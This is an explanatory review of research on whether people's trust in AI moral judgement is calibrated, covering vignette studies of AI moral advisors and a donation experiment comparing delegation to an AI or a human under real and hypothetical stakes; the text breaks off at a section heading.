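# Trust in AI moral judgement: is it calibrated, and what changes when the consequences are real?

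## Trust, capability and calibration

Hospitals and banks already use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets scarce treatment and who gets a mortgage. These are moral decisions because they distribute benefit and harm among people. Researchers who study trust in AI moral judgement examine how willing people are to leave such decisions to a machine, and whether that willingness matches what the machine can do.

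When researchers describe a moral dilemma and ask who should decide it, people tend to prefer a human. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) cites, among others, Bigman and Gray (2018), who found people averse to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the machine's decision turned out well. In Hüholt and Szech's own experiment, however, about 30 percent of the participants who could hand a real donation decision to an AI did so, compared with 16 percent of those who could hand it to another participant.

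These findings are more compatible than they seem. Someone who would rather keep machines out of moral decisions may still prefer a machine to an unknown stranger, and 70 percent of the people offered an AI made the decision themselves. But participants were also more willing to use the AI when the donation was real than when it was imaginary, and they rated its moral abilities higher. Perhaps real stakes reveal trust that surveys miss, or perhaps they give people a reason to think well of a machine that can make a hard choice for them. Distinguishing between these explanations requires using the word "trust" carefully.

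### Belief, trust and reliance

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed decades of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machinery, and found that researchers had defined trust as a belief, an attitude, an intention or a behaviour. They argued for keeping these separate, and the distinction matters even more for moral decisions. Here, a capability belief is what a person thinks about how well an AI makes moral decisions. Trust is the willingness to depend on the AI. Reliance is acting on the AI's output or handing it the decision, whatever the person believes about it. Delegation is reliance in which the AI, or another person, decides in one's place.

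Belief, trust and reliance usually move together. In Lee and See's account, beliefs feed an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an act if circumstances allow. But trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. People can also believe a system is capable without trusting it. A patient might accept that an AI weighs risks as well as any doctor, and still refuse to depend on it because nobody would answer for a mistake.

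In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) directly observed a gap between belief and reliance. Participants chose whether to tie a cash bonus to a person's forecasts (usually their own) or to a statistical model's. Most participants who had equal confidence in both still chose the person's forecasts.

People can also rely completely on a system they believe has little capability. Imagine a hospital manager who must take a nurse away from one of two wards. She thinks the scheduling software can't assess what is at stake, but she dreads the choice and lets the software make it. She wants relief from deciding, which she gets even if the software chooses badly. Something similar happens when people delegate to each other. Hüholt and Szech cite work by Steffel and colleagues in which people making choices for others delegated more when both outcomes were bad, and cared more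 about passing on the responsibility than about the delegate's expertise.

A researcher who counts delegations is therefore measuring reliance, and can't infer from the count what people believe about the AI's capability. Asking people about their beliefs helps, but the timing matters. Both Dietvorst and colleagues and Hüholt and Szech asked after the choice, when participants may already have been trying to justify it.

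### Calibration

Trust is calibrated when it matches a system's actual capability. Overtrust exceeds that capability, and undertrust (Lee and See call it distrust) falls short of it. In *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, Ferrario (2024) defines a user's perception as calibrated when the user's degree of confidence that a system is trustworthy equals the objective probability that it is.

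Suppose an adviser gives the right answer in 70 of 100 cases. A user who expects it to be right in 50 undertrusts it by 20 points, one who expects 70 is calibrated, and one who expects 90 overtrusts it by 20 points. All three know how often they would be right on their own, and each follows the adviser or their own judgement, whichever they expect to be right more often.

| User expects the adviser to be right in | Trust | Right answers if the user alone would get 60 | Right answers if the user alone would get 80 |
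|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | Undertrust | 60 (decides alone) | 80 (decides alone) |
| 70 of 100 | Calibrated | 70 (follows adviser) | 80 (decides alone) |
| 90 of 100 | Overtrust | 70 (follows adviser) | 70 (follows adviser) |

Miscalibration leads to ten fewer right answers in two of the six cells and no fewer in the others. When users would get 60 right on their own, the overtrusting user relies on the AI appropriately despite a mistaken belief about it. This user behaves exactly as the calibrated user does, so an observer could not tell them apart from their behaviour alone.

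An adviser's accuracy can also vary with the difficulty of the case. If it is right in 45 of 50 easy cases and 25 of 50 hard ones, its overall accuracy is 70 percent. A user who expects 70 percent throughout is calibrated overall, but trusts the adviser too little on easy cases and too much on hard ones. Lee and See use the term resolution for how precisely a person's trust reflects such differences.

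Measuring whether trust is calibrated requires knowing how good the adviser is. In their survey of the field, *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) left out studies that only showed trust rising or falling, because without information on the system's ability nobody can judge whether the change was appropriate. The 96 papers they kept include tasks such as screening bags for dangerous objects, classifying plants and running an orange juice pasteuriser, where an experimenter can check the answer.

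### What counts as a right answer

Moral decisions rarely have an agreed correct answer. Hüholt and Szech chose their donation task partly because it has no universally correct one. A researcher has to choose among several possible standards before saying that an AI is "right in 70 of 100" moral cases.

- Agreement with the public is the share of cases in which the AI picks what most people would pick. It is easy to count, but majorities can be wrong, and the score depends on whose public the researcher asks.
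- Expert ratings come from people such as ethicists or clinicians, who grade the AI's verdicts or its reasons. They can reward a good argument for an unpopular conclusion. Experts disagree, however, and Hüholt and Szech doubt that expertise means much in a dilemma with no clear right or wrong.
- Consistency is giving the same verdict when only morally irrelevant details change, such as the wording or the order of the options. Testing it requires no answer key, but a system can be consistently wrong.
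- Noticing what matters morally means picking out the features of a case that bear on the decision, for instance a broken promise or a person whom nobody consulted. An AI may do this well and still weigh the features badly.

Any claim that people overtrust AI moral judgement is relative to a standard. Suppose an AI sides with the majority in 90 of 100 cases but keeps its verdict under rewording in only 70. A user who expects 80 on both counts undertrusts it by the standard of public agreement and overtrusts it by the standard of consistency, so there is no answer to whether the user overtrusts it overall. Ferrario reaches a similar but more general position by building on the idea of "contracts", explicit properties such as accuracy or fairness that an AI must maintain in a given use. On his account, a system is trustworthy with respect to some contract. A claim of overtrust also needs a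 score for the AI and an expectation from the user that refer to the same thing. A rating from 1 to 5 of agreement that AI can make good moral decisions does not meet that requirement, since no test result corresponds to a 3.

### Reading the experiments

Ratings of that kind can still show whether beliefs change, provided the researchers compare groups formed by random assignment. Because chance decides which version of an experiment each participant enters, the groups resemble each other on average in age, temperament and prior opinion of AI, and a difference in their answers reflects the version they saw, plus some luck. People who delegated to the AI are not such a group, because they selected themselves and may have thought well of it from the start. Hüholt and Szech therefore test their main claim about beliefs by comparing everyone assigned to each version, including those who declined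 to delegate.

The comparison throughout is between a real-consequence condition, in which participants' choices are or may be carried out, and a hypothetical-consequence condition, in which participants know that their choices will not be carried out. Researchers often carry out only some of the choices in the real-consequence condition. Hüholt and Szech, for example, paid out the donation for one participant in ten. Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference in results to the condition as a whole, but if the two conditions differ in more than the stakes, researchers cannot tell which feature caused it.

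An interaction effect is a difference between differences. Suppose real stakes raise the number of people who delegate to an AI from 20 in 100 to 30, and lower the number who delegate to a human from 20 to 15. The interaction is the 15-point difference between a rise of 10 and a fall of 5. Someone who averaged over both kinds of delegate would see a rise from 20 to 22.5 and might conclude that stakes hardly matter. Hüholt and Szech found a similar pattern, with smaller numbers.

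In a study with more than 4,800 participants, even slight differences can be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce one as large. Among Hüholt and Szech's participants who had an AI as the possible delegate, the average rating of AI's moral capability was 2.63 out of 5 when the donation was imaginary and 2.81 when it was real. This gives a Cohen's d of 0.17, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the real-donation group would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

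That shift is modest, but it bears on calibration. Paying out a donation does not make an AI any better at moral decisions, so the two averages cannot both match its capability. The ratings alone do not show which average is closer.

### Aversion, wiggle room and motivated belief

Algorithm aversion means preferring a human to an algorithm even where the algorithm does as well or better. The term comes from Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants predicted the success of business students or ranked US states by airline passengers. A statistical model was more accurate than people in all five studies, and on the airline task human forecasts had 90 to 97 percent more error than the model's. Yet participants who had seen the model forecast, and therefore err, bet on it less often than those who had not. Participants who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts were among the least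 likely to choose the model, although 83 percent of them had seen it do better.

This is undertrust in the full sense, because the forecasts could be checked against outcomes. But people don't always undertrust algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. Researchers have since applied the term "algorithm aversion" to moral decisions, often without showing that the machine does as well as a person by any standard. Without that evidence, the term describes a preference that may or may not be a mistake.

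Moral wiggle room is ambiguity in a situation that lets people act in their own interest and still think well of themselves. Dana, Weber and Kuang introduced the term in 2007 with an experiment that Spiekermann describes in detail in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (2013). One participant chose between taking $6 and leaving a stranger $1, or taking $5 and leaving the stranger $5. In this version, 74 percent chose the equal split. In another version, there was an even chance that the stranger's payoffs were swapped, so taking $6 might do no harm, and participants could click a button for free to find out. Here 44 percent did not click, and 86 percent of those took the $6.

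Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment. *Ignorance by choice* (2023), a meta-analysis covering 6,531 participants, found that 40 percent avoided easily available information about how their choices would affect others. The evidence it reports is consistent with people seeking excuses to keep a good opinion of themselves. Spiekermann mentions a more charitable interpretation, that some participants sincerely believe fairness requires less of them when they are uncertain about the outcome.

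A motivated belief is one that a person holds because it is convenient, not because the evidence supports it. Spiekermann recounts an experiment by Konow (2000) that comes close to showing such a belief form. Participants worked in pairs, and both members prepared the same number of letters but at arbitrarily different rates of pay. The better-paid member then divided the joint earnings, keeping 59 percent on average. Next, the better-paid participants divided money between two strangers in matching positions, with nothing to gain themselves. They still gave more to the better-paid stranger, whereas a control group who had never divided money for their own benefit split it equally. Some of the better-paid participants apparently came to think a rule was fair because they had profited from it, although Spiekermann allows that they may simply have identified with the better-paid stranger.

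Hüholt and Szech propose that people may be tempted to do the same with AI. Few people can check how well an AI makes moral decisions, and that uncertainty gives them wiggle room. A person who wants to avoid a hard choice can decide that the AI is capable and delegate the choice with a clear conscience. Hüholt and Szech call this change in belief "belief adaptation".

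## What people say about AI moral decisions in imagined scenarios

Much of the evidence that people distrust AI with moral decisions comes from vignette studies. A researcher writes a short story about a decision, varies who makes it, and asks participants for their opinion. The participants judge as outsiders, and their answers affect no one. These studies measure trust by ratings and are good at showing which details of a story change those ratings.

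*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) bases its finding on nine studies of imagined scenarios. Dinerstein's *Moral Judgments Are Better Left To Humans Not Machines* describes the medical scenario as surgery to correct paralysis with a 5 percent risk of death, and the military scenario as a drone attack that would injure or kill civilians.

Participants still objected to a machine's decision when it had turned out well, so their objection can't rest only on the harm the decision causes. But this doesn't show that people trust machines too little. One good outcome is weak evidence of reliability, since reckless decisions often turn out well too. Someone who hears that a machine risked a patient's life and the patient survived can reasonably think the machine should never have been allowed to take that risk. The objection may not concern capability at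 all. A defendant might want a human judge, however accurate the machine is, because she thinks she is entitled to one.

### Minds that think and feel

Bigman and Gray's explanation is that people see morality as requiring a full human mind, one that can both think and feel, and don't believe machines have one. This draws on mind perception theory, which holds that people judge a mind in two separate ways: by its agency, meaning how well it can plan and act, and by its experience, meaning how far it can have sensations and emotions. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) traces the theory's popularity to a survey by Gray and colleagues about 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God. Participants gave the robot more agency than a young chimpanzee but less than a five-year-old child, and about as much experience as a dead person.

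Ladak and colleagues asked similar questions about newer machines. Their 975 US participants each rated about half of 26 entities on scales from 0 to 100. Average agency scores for the 14 AI systems ranged from 22 for Jennie, a robot puppy, to 39 for Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. An adult human scored 94. The gap was wider for experience, where the AI systems scored between 5 and 17 and the human 97, and participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock.

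Bigman and Gray report that the perceived lack of thought and feeling mediated the aversion, meaning that participants' ratings of the machine's mind could statistically account for at least part of it. This fits the theory, but the link between those ratings and the aversion is a correlation. People who dislike machines for some other reason may also rate them as having less of a mind.

Ladak and colleagues' results suggest that the moral agency people see in an AI, meaning its capacity to do right or wrong, depends only partly on how much mind they see in it. They measured moral agency by asking how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how far it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. AI systems with more perceived agency or experience tended to score higher. But Cicero, which ranked first among the AI systems on agency, ranked fairly low on moral agency,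 while a Tesla self-driving car ranked first with a score of 55, close to a chimpanzee's. Participants may have held the car responsible because a car can kill people, whatever mind they saw in it. Responsibility for harm is different from the ability to decide well, so the car's score doesn't mean that participants would trust it with a moral decision.

### The same advice from a human and an AI

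Bigman and Gray explored limiting machines to giving advice as one way to make them more acceptable. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) examined how people judge an AI in that role. They ran four preregistered studies with 2,604 UK participants, publicly recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data.

The 1,008 participants in Study 1 were randomly assigned to read about either human experts or AI advisors. They then considered two dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. In one, the death was the means of rescue, for example smothering a crying baby so that soldiers would not find the people hiding nearby. In the other, it was a side effect, for example redirecting poisonous gas from a room with several people into a room with one. One advisor recommended the sacrifice in one dilemma on the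 utilitarian grounds that it would produce the most good overall. A different advisor rejected the sacrifice in the other dilemma on the grounds that killing is wrong. The human and AI advisors gave their recommendations in the same words.

Participants rated the AI advisors as less trustworthy than the human ones and were less willing to trust them on other issues. They would also blame someone more for following an AI's advice than a human's. Study 2, with 1,030 participants, found the same and extended the result to dilemmas about whom to help, such as whether to spend a week rebuilding houses for strangers or keeping a lonely, housebound mother company. Most of the estimated differences in trust were about the size that Myers and Everett class as small to medium, or smaller. Participants also tended to place the AI advisors above the midpoint of the trust scale, so the results show lower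 trust in AI than in a human expert rather than outright distrust.

This may not be algorithm aversion, even though the AI's advice was exactly as good as the human's. Myers and Everett asked how trustworthy the advisor was, and one verdict is weak evidence about the next. When participants agreed with a human's advice, they expected to agree with that human again. They were less ready to expect this of an AI, as if its good advice were more likely to be a fluke. These studies can't show whether that expectation was a prejudice or a sensible guess, because the advisors were invented and had no record to check.

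Participants also had expectations about how an AI would reason. In Study 2, they were more surprised when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice than when a human did. To examine this more closely in Study 3b, 377 participants were shown four unlabelled advisors' verdicts on three versions of a story in which a bomber offers to spare a company's staff if an employee kills a random colleague.

| Advisor | James kills one to save 5 | Julie kills one to save 5 | James kills one to save about 1,000 |
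|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the sacrifice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Always rejects it | No | No | No |
| Responds to the number saved | No | No | Yes |
| Responds to who is deciding | No | Yes | No |

Participants most trusted the advisor that always rejected the sacrifice, and least trusted the one whose verdict depended on whether James or Julie was deciding. Trust in the other two did not differ reliably. When Myers and Everett asked which advisor was most likely to be an AI, 48.5 percent picked the one that always accepted the sacrifice. The largest group, 38.2 percent, thought the human was the one that always rejected it. People may therefore be reluctant to take moral advice from AI partly because they expect it to be strictly utilitarian, and less because they expect it to be erratic.

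As the final column of the table shows, raising the stakes in the vignette meant that two hundred times as many lives depended on the decision. Participants trusted the advisor that ignored this change more than the one that responded to it, but they personally gained and lost nothing in either version. Raising the stakes for a story's characters doesn't raise them for the participant, so comparing grave and less grave stories can't show how people behave when a decision has real consequences.

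The result also matters for calibration. Although good judges keep their verdict when only the decision-maker's name changes, keeping it when the number of lives changes may not show good judgement. A developer who wanted to win trust could build an advisor that never recommended a sacrifice, even where this made the advice worse. Myers and Everett warn of this conflict between being trusted and being trustworthy.

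### Inferring morality from intelligence

The participants who doubted AI advisors knew almost nothing about what those systems could do. People's opinions change considerably when a researcher tells them that an AI is intelligent. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, by Myers and Everett, reports nine preregistered studies in which about 3,900 participants consistently expected a more intelligent AI to be more moral.

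The studies varied the AI's intelligence in several ways. Some participants read an optimistic or a pessimistic expert account of future AI. Others read that experts had tested a system called OmegaAI and found its intelligence either extremely high or very low. Others rated an AI before and after reading that a breakthrough had rapidly made it far more intelligent. One pilot study used a breakthrough in vaccine research to illustrate intelligence, but this made the AI look beneficial as well as intelligent, so the later studies used general descriptions.

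Studies 2a, 2b and 3 defined intelligence more narrowly, as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent is working towards. An AI could be intelligent by this definition whether its goal was good or bad. These studies also divided morality into moral competence and moral motivation. Moral competence meant knowing moral norms, predicting whether actions would turn out well or badly, and explaining why an action was right or wrong. Moral motivation meant caring about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair.

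In Study 2b, participants read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom, and in both cases the character's intelligence rose from very low to superhuman. On a seven-point scale, the AI's ratings rose by about 2.5 points for moral competence, 1.75 for moral motivation and 2 for trustworthiness. Tom's rating for moral competence rose by about as much as the AI's, but his rating for moral motivation rose by only 0.84 points and his rating for trustworthiness hardly rose.

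Showing people a "before" and an "after" may prompt them to report a change. Study 2a avoided this by giving each group a description of either high or low intelligence. The same pattern appeared, though the effect was much weaker on motivation than on competence. Participants trusted the highly intelligent AI about as much as the human. In Study 3, Myers and Everett asked participants how the breakthrough would change the agent, and they expected both competence and motivation to rise. They also expected the AI to become more dangerous, so their greater trust did not mean they felt safer.

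The inference about competence is reasonable, since a machine that understands more about the world may well understand more about moral norms. The inference about motivation is much harder to justify. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others have defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent agent can have more or less any final goal. Some philosophers disagree, arguing that anyone who fully understood moral reasons would be moved by them. Even if they are right, the participants had no evidence that OmegaAI understood moral reasons that fully.

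Myers and Everett suggest that some participants may also have assumed that an AI's developers would make sure it behaved ethically. An AI of very low intelligence might seem incapable of wanting anything. If so, part of the rise in motivation would reflect a change from having no motives to having some.

People who infer an AI's morality from its intelligence can misplace their trust even when their estimates are right on average. Myers and Everett note that today's more capable AI systems tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, which a developer can leave out. Suppose two systems are equally intelligent, but one has safety training and decides well in 90 of 100 moral cases, while the other lacks it and decides well in 50. A user who judges by intelligence expects the same from both, say 70. That user is right on average,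 but undertrusts the trained system by 20 points and overtrusts the untrained one by 20. In Lee and See's terms, the user's trust lacks resolution, because it doesn't account for the safety training that makes the two systems differ.

### Enforcing rules and making them

Opinions also depend on the job the AI is given. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes moral decision-making (working out what is acceptable) from moral compliance (upholding rules that someone else has set). In the last of its five studies, 302 US participants imagined a clothing company that wanted to keep forced labour out of its supply chain but could make more money by being lax. About half read that the company had adopted external labour standards and needed someone to enforce them. The others read that it had no such standards and needed someone to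 define them.

The participants then used a slider to indicate whether they thought a human called Everett or an AI called Evalu8 would produce more ethical outcomes in the role. On a scale where 0 favoured the human and 100 the AI, the average was 46.89 for compliance and 34.47 for decision-making. The difference was fairly small (Cohen's d = 0.34), but chance alone would seldom produce one this large.

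Both averages are on the human side of 50. The preference for a human decision-maker is clear, but individual answers varied so widely that the average for compliance is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. In explaining their answers, 35 percent of the compliance group mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, and 33 percent thought that moral situations need a human. In the decision-making group, the figures were 18 percent and 52 percent.

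Nyilasy and colleagues' other four studies look more favourable to AI. In one, 299 participants read about a bank that had put either an AI or a human in charge of ethical compliance. They rated the bank 5.24 out of 7 with the AI and 4.21 with the human. But the bank paid its executives according to profit, which gave participants an obvious reason to suspect a human in that role. In the final study, the human was no longer described as an executive, and the AI had no advantage. Participants in that study also answered a different question, so the new description may not fully explain the result.

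In another of the studies, Nyilasy and colleagues directly tested whether suspicion explains the AI's advantage by telling some participants that the agent, human or AI, had previously put financial gain before ethical guidelines. If people prefer an AI because they think it has no selfish motives, this information should have removed the preference. Intentions to buy the company's shoes fell sharply for both agents, but the AI kept the same lead of about 0.3 points. Nyilasy and colleagues reply that participants still suspected the human more than the AI, so the manipulation had not made suspicion of the two equal. That is possible, but it means the evidence for the role of suspicion is still mainly correlational.

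### From observer to decision-maker

These ratings help predict how people will react to others' decisions. If a hospital lets an AI decide which patients get a scarce treatment, most people who approve or complain will be observers, much like the participants in a vignette study.

Predicting what the same people would do in the hospital manager's place is much harder. An observer can insist that a human should decide without having to make the decision. The manager who dreads taking a nurse away from a ward may sincerely believe that other managers shouldn't leave such choices to software, and still use it herself. Her alternatives are also different. Myers and Everett compared AI advisors with human experts, but a person facing a decision may have to choose between an AI, a stranger and their own judgement.

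The ratings could either overstate or understate how much people would use AI for real moral decisions. Relief from a hard choice would make people use AI more than their answers suggest. Fear of blame could make them use it less, since Myers and Everett's participants would blame someone more for following an AI's advice than a human's, although this should matter only if others find out. Myers and Everett say it is unclear whether people would use artificial moral advisors when given a real choice. Hüholt and Szech gave participants such a choice and found them more willing to delegate to an AI when the donation was real. None of the vignette studies followed its participants into a real decision, so nobody knows whether the people who rated AI lowest would also be the ones to refuse its help.

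## The donation experiment: delegating a real or an imagined choice

Hüholt and Szech gave people a moral decision and a way to avoid making it. More than 5,600 people took part in their two main studies, both online. Over half faced a real decision that could send money to a charity, and the rest only imagined it.

### The choice

The decision was between two charities. If participants did nothing, $5 would go to the Against Malaria Foundation, enough for one child's mosquito net. If they stepped in, $7 would go to Helen Keller International instead, enough to give seven children vitamin A. Malaria and vitamin A deficiency both kill young children. Participants read that GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator, rated both programmes among the best places to donate. Their own payment was the same whatever they chose.

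Hüholt and Szech took two features from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a bystander can redirect a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Participants had to weigh helping one child against helping seven, and they had 20 seconds to intervene if they wanted to change the outcome. The donation choice is gentler than the trolley problem because neither option harms anyone, but 68 percent of the participants in Study 1 still called it morally significant or very significant. Among those who decided for themselves, some chose vitamin A because it would reach more children, while others chose the net because it lasts or because malaria seemed deadlier.

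Before the countdown started, participants could click a button to delegate the choice. Chance determined whether they were offered an AI or another participant as the delegate. Nobody could choose between the two, so the studies compare groups offered different delegates and don't show which delegate individuals would prefer.

Anyone who delegated skipped the donation screen and never learned which charity received the money. The researchers withheld the outcome so that regret or relief about it would not affect the results. This also meant that delegating let people avoid both making the choice and finding out whether the delegate had chosen well.

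In the real-consequence condition, participants knew that a computer would select about one in ten of them at the end, and that the researchers would carry out only the decisions of those selected.

### What the AI was

The human and AI delegates were more alike than participants could have guessed, because both were based on other participants' choices. When someone delegated to a human, the researchers copied the choice of another participant drawn at random. When someone delegated to the AI, a deep neural network made the choice. This is a program that learns patterns from examples, in this case the choices of participants who had not delegated. Its inputs included how much weight people gave to cost-effectiveness and to the number of people affected. Hüholt and Szech describe it as emulating how humans behaved in this task.

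The AI therefore had no source of moral judgement apart from the participants, and no independent basis for choosing between nets and vitamins. Participants who delegated to it got an imitation of how people in the study chose, instead of the actual choice of one of those people. The network may have averaged out some hasty individual choices. If it used the delegator's own priorities, its choice may also have been closer than a random stranger's to what the delegator would have picked.

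What the network learned also depended on whose choices it copied. In Study 1, 56 percent of the mostly student participants who decided which charity should receive a donation chose vitamin A. In Study 2, 59 percent of the Germans and 65 percent of the Americans who decided for themselves left the money with the net charity, although some may have let the 20 seconds run out. A network trained on the students would lean towards vitamin A, and one trained on the Americans towards nets. If agreement with the public were the standard, each would look worse when judged against the other group's choices.

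Participants read only that an AI would determine the donation, and nothing about its design, quality or training data. Hüholt and Szech reason that such details tend to make people more willing to use an AI, so they call the preference they observed a lower bound. That may be right for reassuring details, but a participant who learned that the AI copied other participants might have lost the main reason for preferring it to another participant.

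### Study 1: an AI or another participant

All 800 participants in Study 1, most of them students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, faced real consequences. Of the 400 who could delegate to an AI, 68 (17 percent) did, compared with 27 (6.75 percent) of the 400 who could delegate to another participant. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand such studies.

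The researchers also varied the framing, so that some participants chose which charity would receive a donation (the gain version) and others chose which of two donation vouchers to destroy (the loss version). Earlier work had found people more eager to delegate when both outcomes are bad, so Hüholt and Szech expected more delegation in the loss version, especially to AI. They found no significant difference. Overall, 11.19 percent delegated in the gain version and 12.56 percent in the loss version. Delegation to AI was 17.73 percent for gains and 16.24 percent for losses. Delegation to a human rose from 4.52 to 8.96 percent, but so few people delegated to a human that the increase could easily be due to chance. The conclusion that framing has no effect is a little too strong for these data, but there is no sign that people delegated more to AI when they had to destroy a voucher.

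Asked to explain their choice in their own words, participants who delegated to AI gave different reasons from those who delegated to a human. Of the 68 who delegated to AI, 30 (44.12 percent) said that it would make a better decision. Only 1 of the 27 who delegated to a human (3.70 percent) said this about the other participant. Those who delegated to a human more often said that they wanted to hand over responsibility (44.44 percent against 19.12 percent), and that they found the choice difficult or had no clear preference (51.85 percent against 32.35 percent).

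This is the experiment's clearest sign of misplaced trust. The AI had learned to choose from other participants, so there was little more reason to expect a good decision from it than from a randomly drawn participant. People who expected more of it were mistaken, but nothing in the study could have corrected them. Someone who knew only that "an AI" would decide might reasonably have imagined a system that had read the medical evidence and compared costs per life saved.

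Hüholt and Szech lean towards reading these answers, which people gave after choosing, as excuses rather than reasons. They describe delegators as turning the AI into a kind of "magic wizard" that is better at solving the problem, though nobody explains why.

People who rated the choice as harder were more likely to delegate it. The share who delegated rose from 9.8 percent among those who rated the choice very easy to 23.7 percent among those who rated it very difficult, and the same pattern appeared in Study 2. This makes it unlikely that delegators didn't care which charity got the money. However, people who had already delegated may have described the choice as harder than they found it.

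### Study 2: real and imagined consequences

For Study 2, the researchers recruited 894 people in Germany, representative by age and gender, and 3,949 in the United States, representative by age, gender and ethnicity. They kept only the gain version and added a condition with hypothetical consequences. Participants in that condition read about the same charities but said only whether they would delegate, and those who said they would decide for themselves never had to pick a charity. The two conditions therefore differ in more than the payout, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

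Across both conditions, 27.8 percent delegated when an AI was available and 18.32 percent when a human was. This gap did not differ reliably between the two countries, or by age, gender or ethnicity. The table shows the conditions separately and includes a later check, described below.

| Study | Consequences | Delegated to AI | Delegated to a human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (800 people) | Real | 17.0% | 6.75% | 10.25 points |
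| Study 2 (4,843 people) | Real | 29.74% | 15.93% | 13.81 points |
| Study 2 | Hypothetical | 25.92% | 20.67% | 5.25 points |
| Later check (592 people) | Real | 18.6% | 11.0% | 7.6 points |

Hüholt and Szech had predicted that real consequences would increase delegation, mainly to AI. Overall delegation hardly changed, at 22.78 percent with real consequences and 23.30 percent without. Delegation to AI rose by 3.8 points, as predicted, but delegation to humans unexpectedly fell by 4.7 points. The interaction, which is the difference between these two changes, is about 8.6 points. More than half of it comes from people being less willing to delegate to a human.

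The paper overstates the AI result when it says that delegation to AI was 40 percent less likely when consequences were hypothetical. The share of people who delegated to AI was 29.74 percent with real consequences and 25.92 percent with hypothetical ones. The 40 percent comes from the interaction, which was measured in odds, meaning the number of people who delegated divided by the number who did not. Going from real to hypothetical consequences lowered the odds of delegating to AI by 17 percent and raised the odds of delegating to a human by about 38 percent. Dividing 0.83 by 1.38 gives 0.60, so the 40 percent describes the change for AI relative to the change for humans.

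Participants who only imagined the choice were still 5 points more likely to delegate to an AI than to a person. Real consequences widened this gap, but since it existed without them, they can't be the only reason the experiment seems to contradict the vignette studies. It probably also matters that the human delegate was a stranger, whereas Myers and Everett's studies used human experts.

People may have avoided delegating to a human out of consideration. The original instructions said that another participant's behaviour would determine the donation, so some people may have thought that delegating would give that participant an unpleasant task. Hüholt and Szech tested this with 592 people in the United States, all facing real consequences. One group saw an extra notice in red explaining that the selected person had already decided and would have nothing more to do. In that group, 11.6 percent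 delegated, compared with 11 percent under the original wording and 18.6 percent when an AI was available. Worry about burdening a stranger therefore can't explain the gap between delegating to a human and delegating to an AI.

The preference ran in the same direction in all three samples, but the share of participants who delegated to AI when the consequences were real ranged from 17 to nearly 30 percent. No single figure should therefore be used to represent the public's willingness to let an AI decide.

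### What participants believed about AI

After the choice, everyone in Study 2 rated three statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including people who could delegate only to a human. In paraphrase, the statements were:

- An AI can choose better than I can between two donations in this situation.
- I fully trust an AI to choose well between two donations in a case like this.
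- AI can make good moral decisions.

Participants also rated AI on the two dimensions of mind perception theory: experience (feelings such as pain, compassion and guilt) and agency (abilities such as planning and foresight).

| Average rating of AI (1 to 5) | AI delegate, real | AI delegate, hypothetical | Human delegate, real | Human delegate, hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (three statements) | 2.81 | 2.63 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
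| Experience | 1.83 | 1.70 | 1.71 | 1.65 |

Real consequences raised the capability rating when the available delegate was an AI (d = 0.17), but the rating stayed at 2.47 when the delegate was a human. The interaction was about 0.16 points, and chance alone would produce one that large in roughly 6 of 1,000 such studies. All four averages were below the midpoint of 3, so even the most favourable group leaned slightly towards disagreeing with the statements.

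These averages conceal a large difference between people who delegated to the AI and those who could have but decided for themselves. The researchers' regression implies that the first group rated it about 3.5 and the second about 2.4. Much of this difference may exist because people who already thought well of AI had more reason to use it. But that can't explain why people randomly given an AI delegate, whether or not they used it, rated AI about 0.25 points higher on average than people given a human delegate. Having the option to delegate to an AI, or using that option, must have changed some of the answers.

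With both kinds of delegate pooled, real consequences changed responses to the general statement about moral decisions most and responses to the comparison with oneself least. Hüholt and Szech write that the change was significant for all three statements, but their appendix gives a p-value of 0.072 for the comparison with oneself, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The weaker result for that comparison counts slightly against the idea that people were looking for an excuse, because the most useful excuse for delegating this choice would be that the AI is better at it than oneself.

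Ratings of agency did not change reliably with real consequences. Ratings of experience rose from 1.70 to 1.83 among people with an AI delegate (d = 0.13), while the rise from 1.65 to 1.71 among those with a human delegate was not significant. Hüholt and Szech find it fitting that ratings of experience rose, because feeling is what people usually think an AI lacks as a moral decision-maker. The evidence is weaker than for capability, because the researchers tested each rise separately and do not report a test of whether a rise of 0.13 points differs from a rise of 0.06. All four averages are also close to the bottom of the scale, so hardly anyone came to think that an AI feels much.

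### Feeling less responsible

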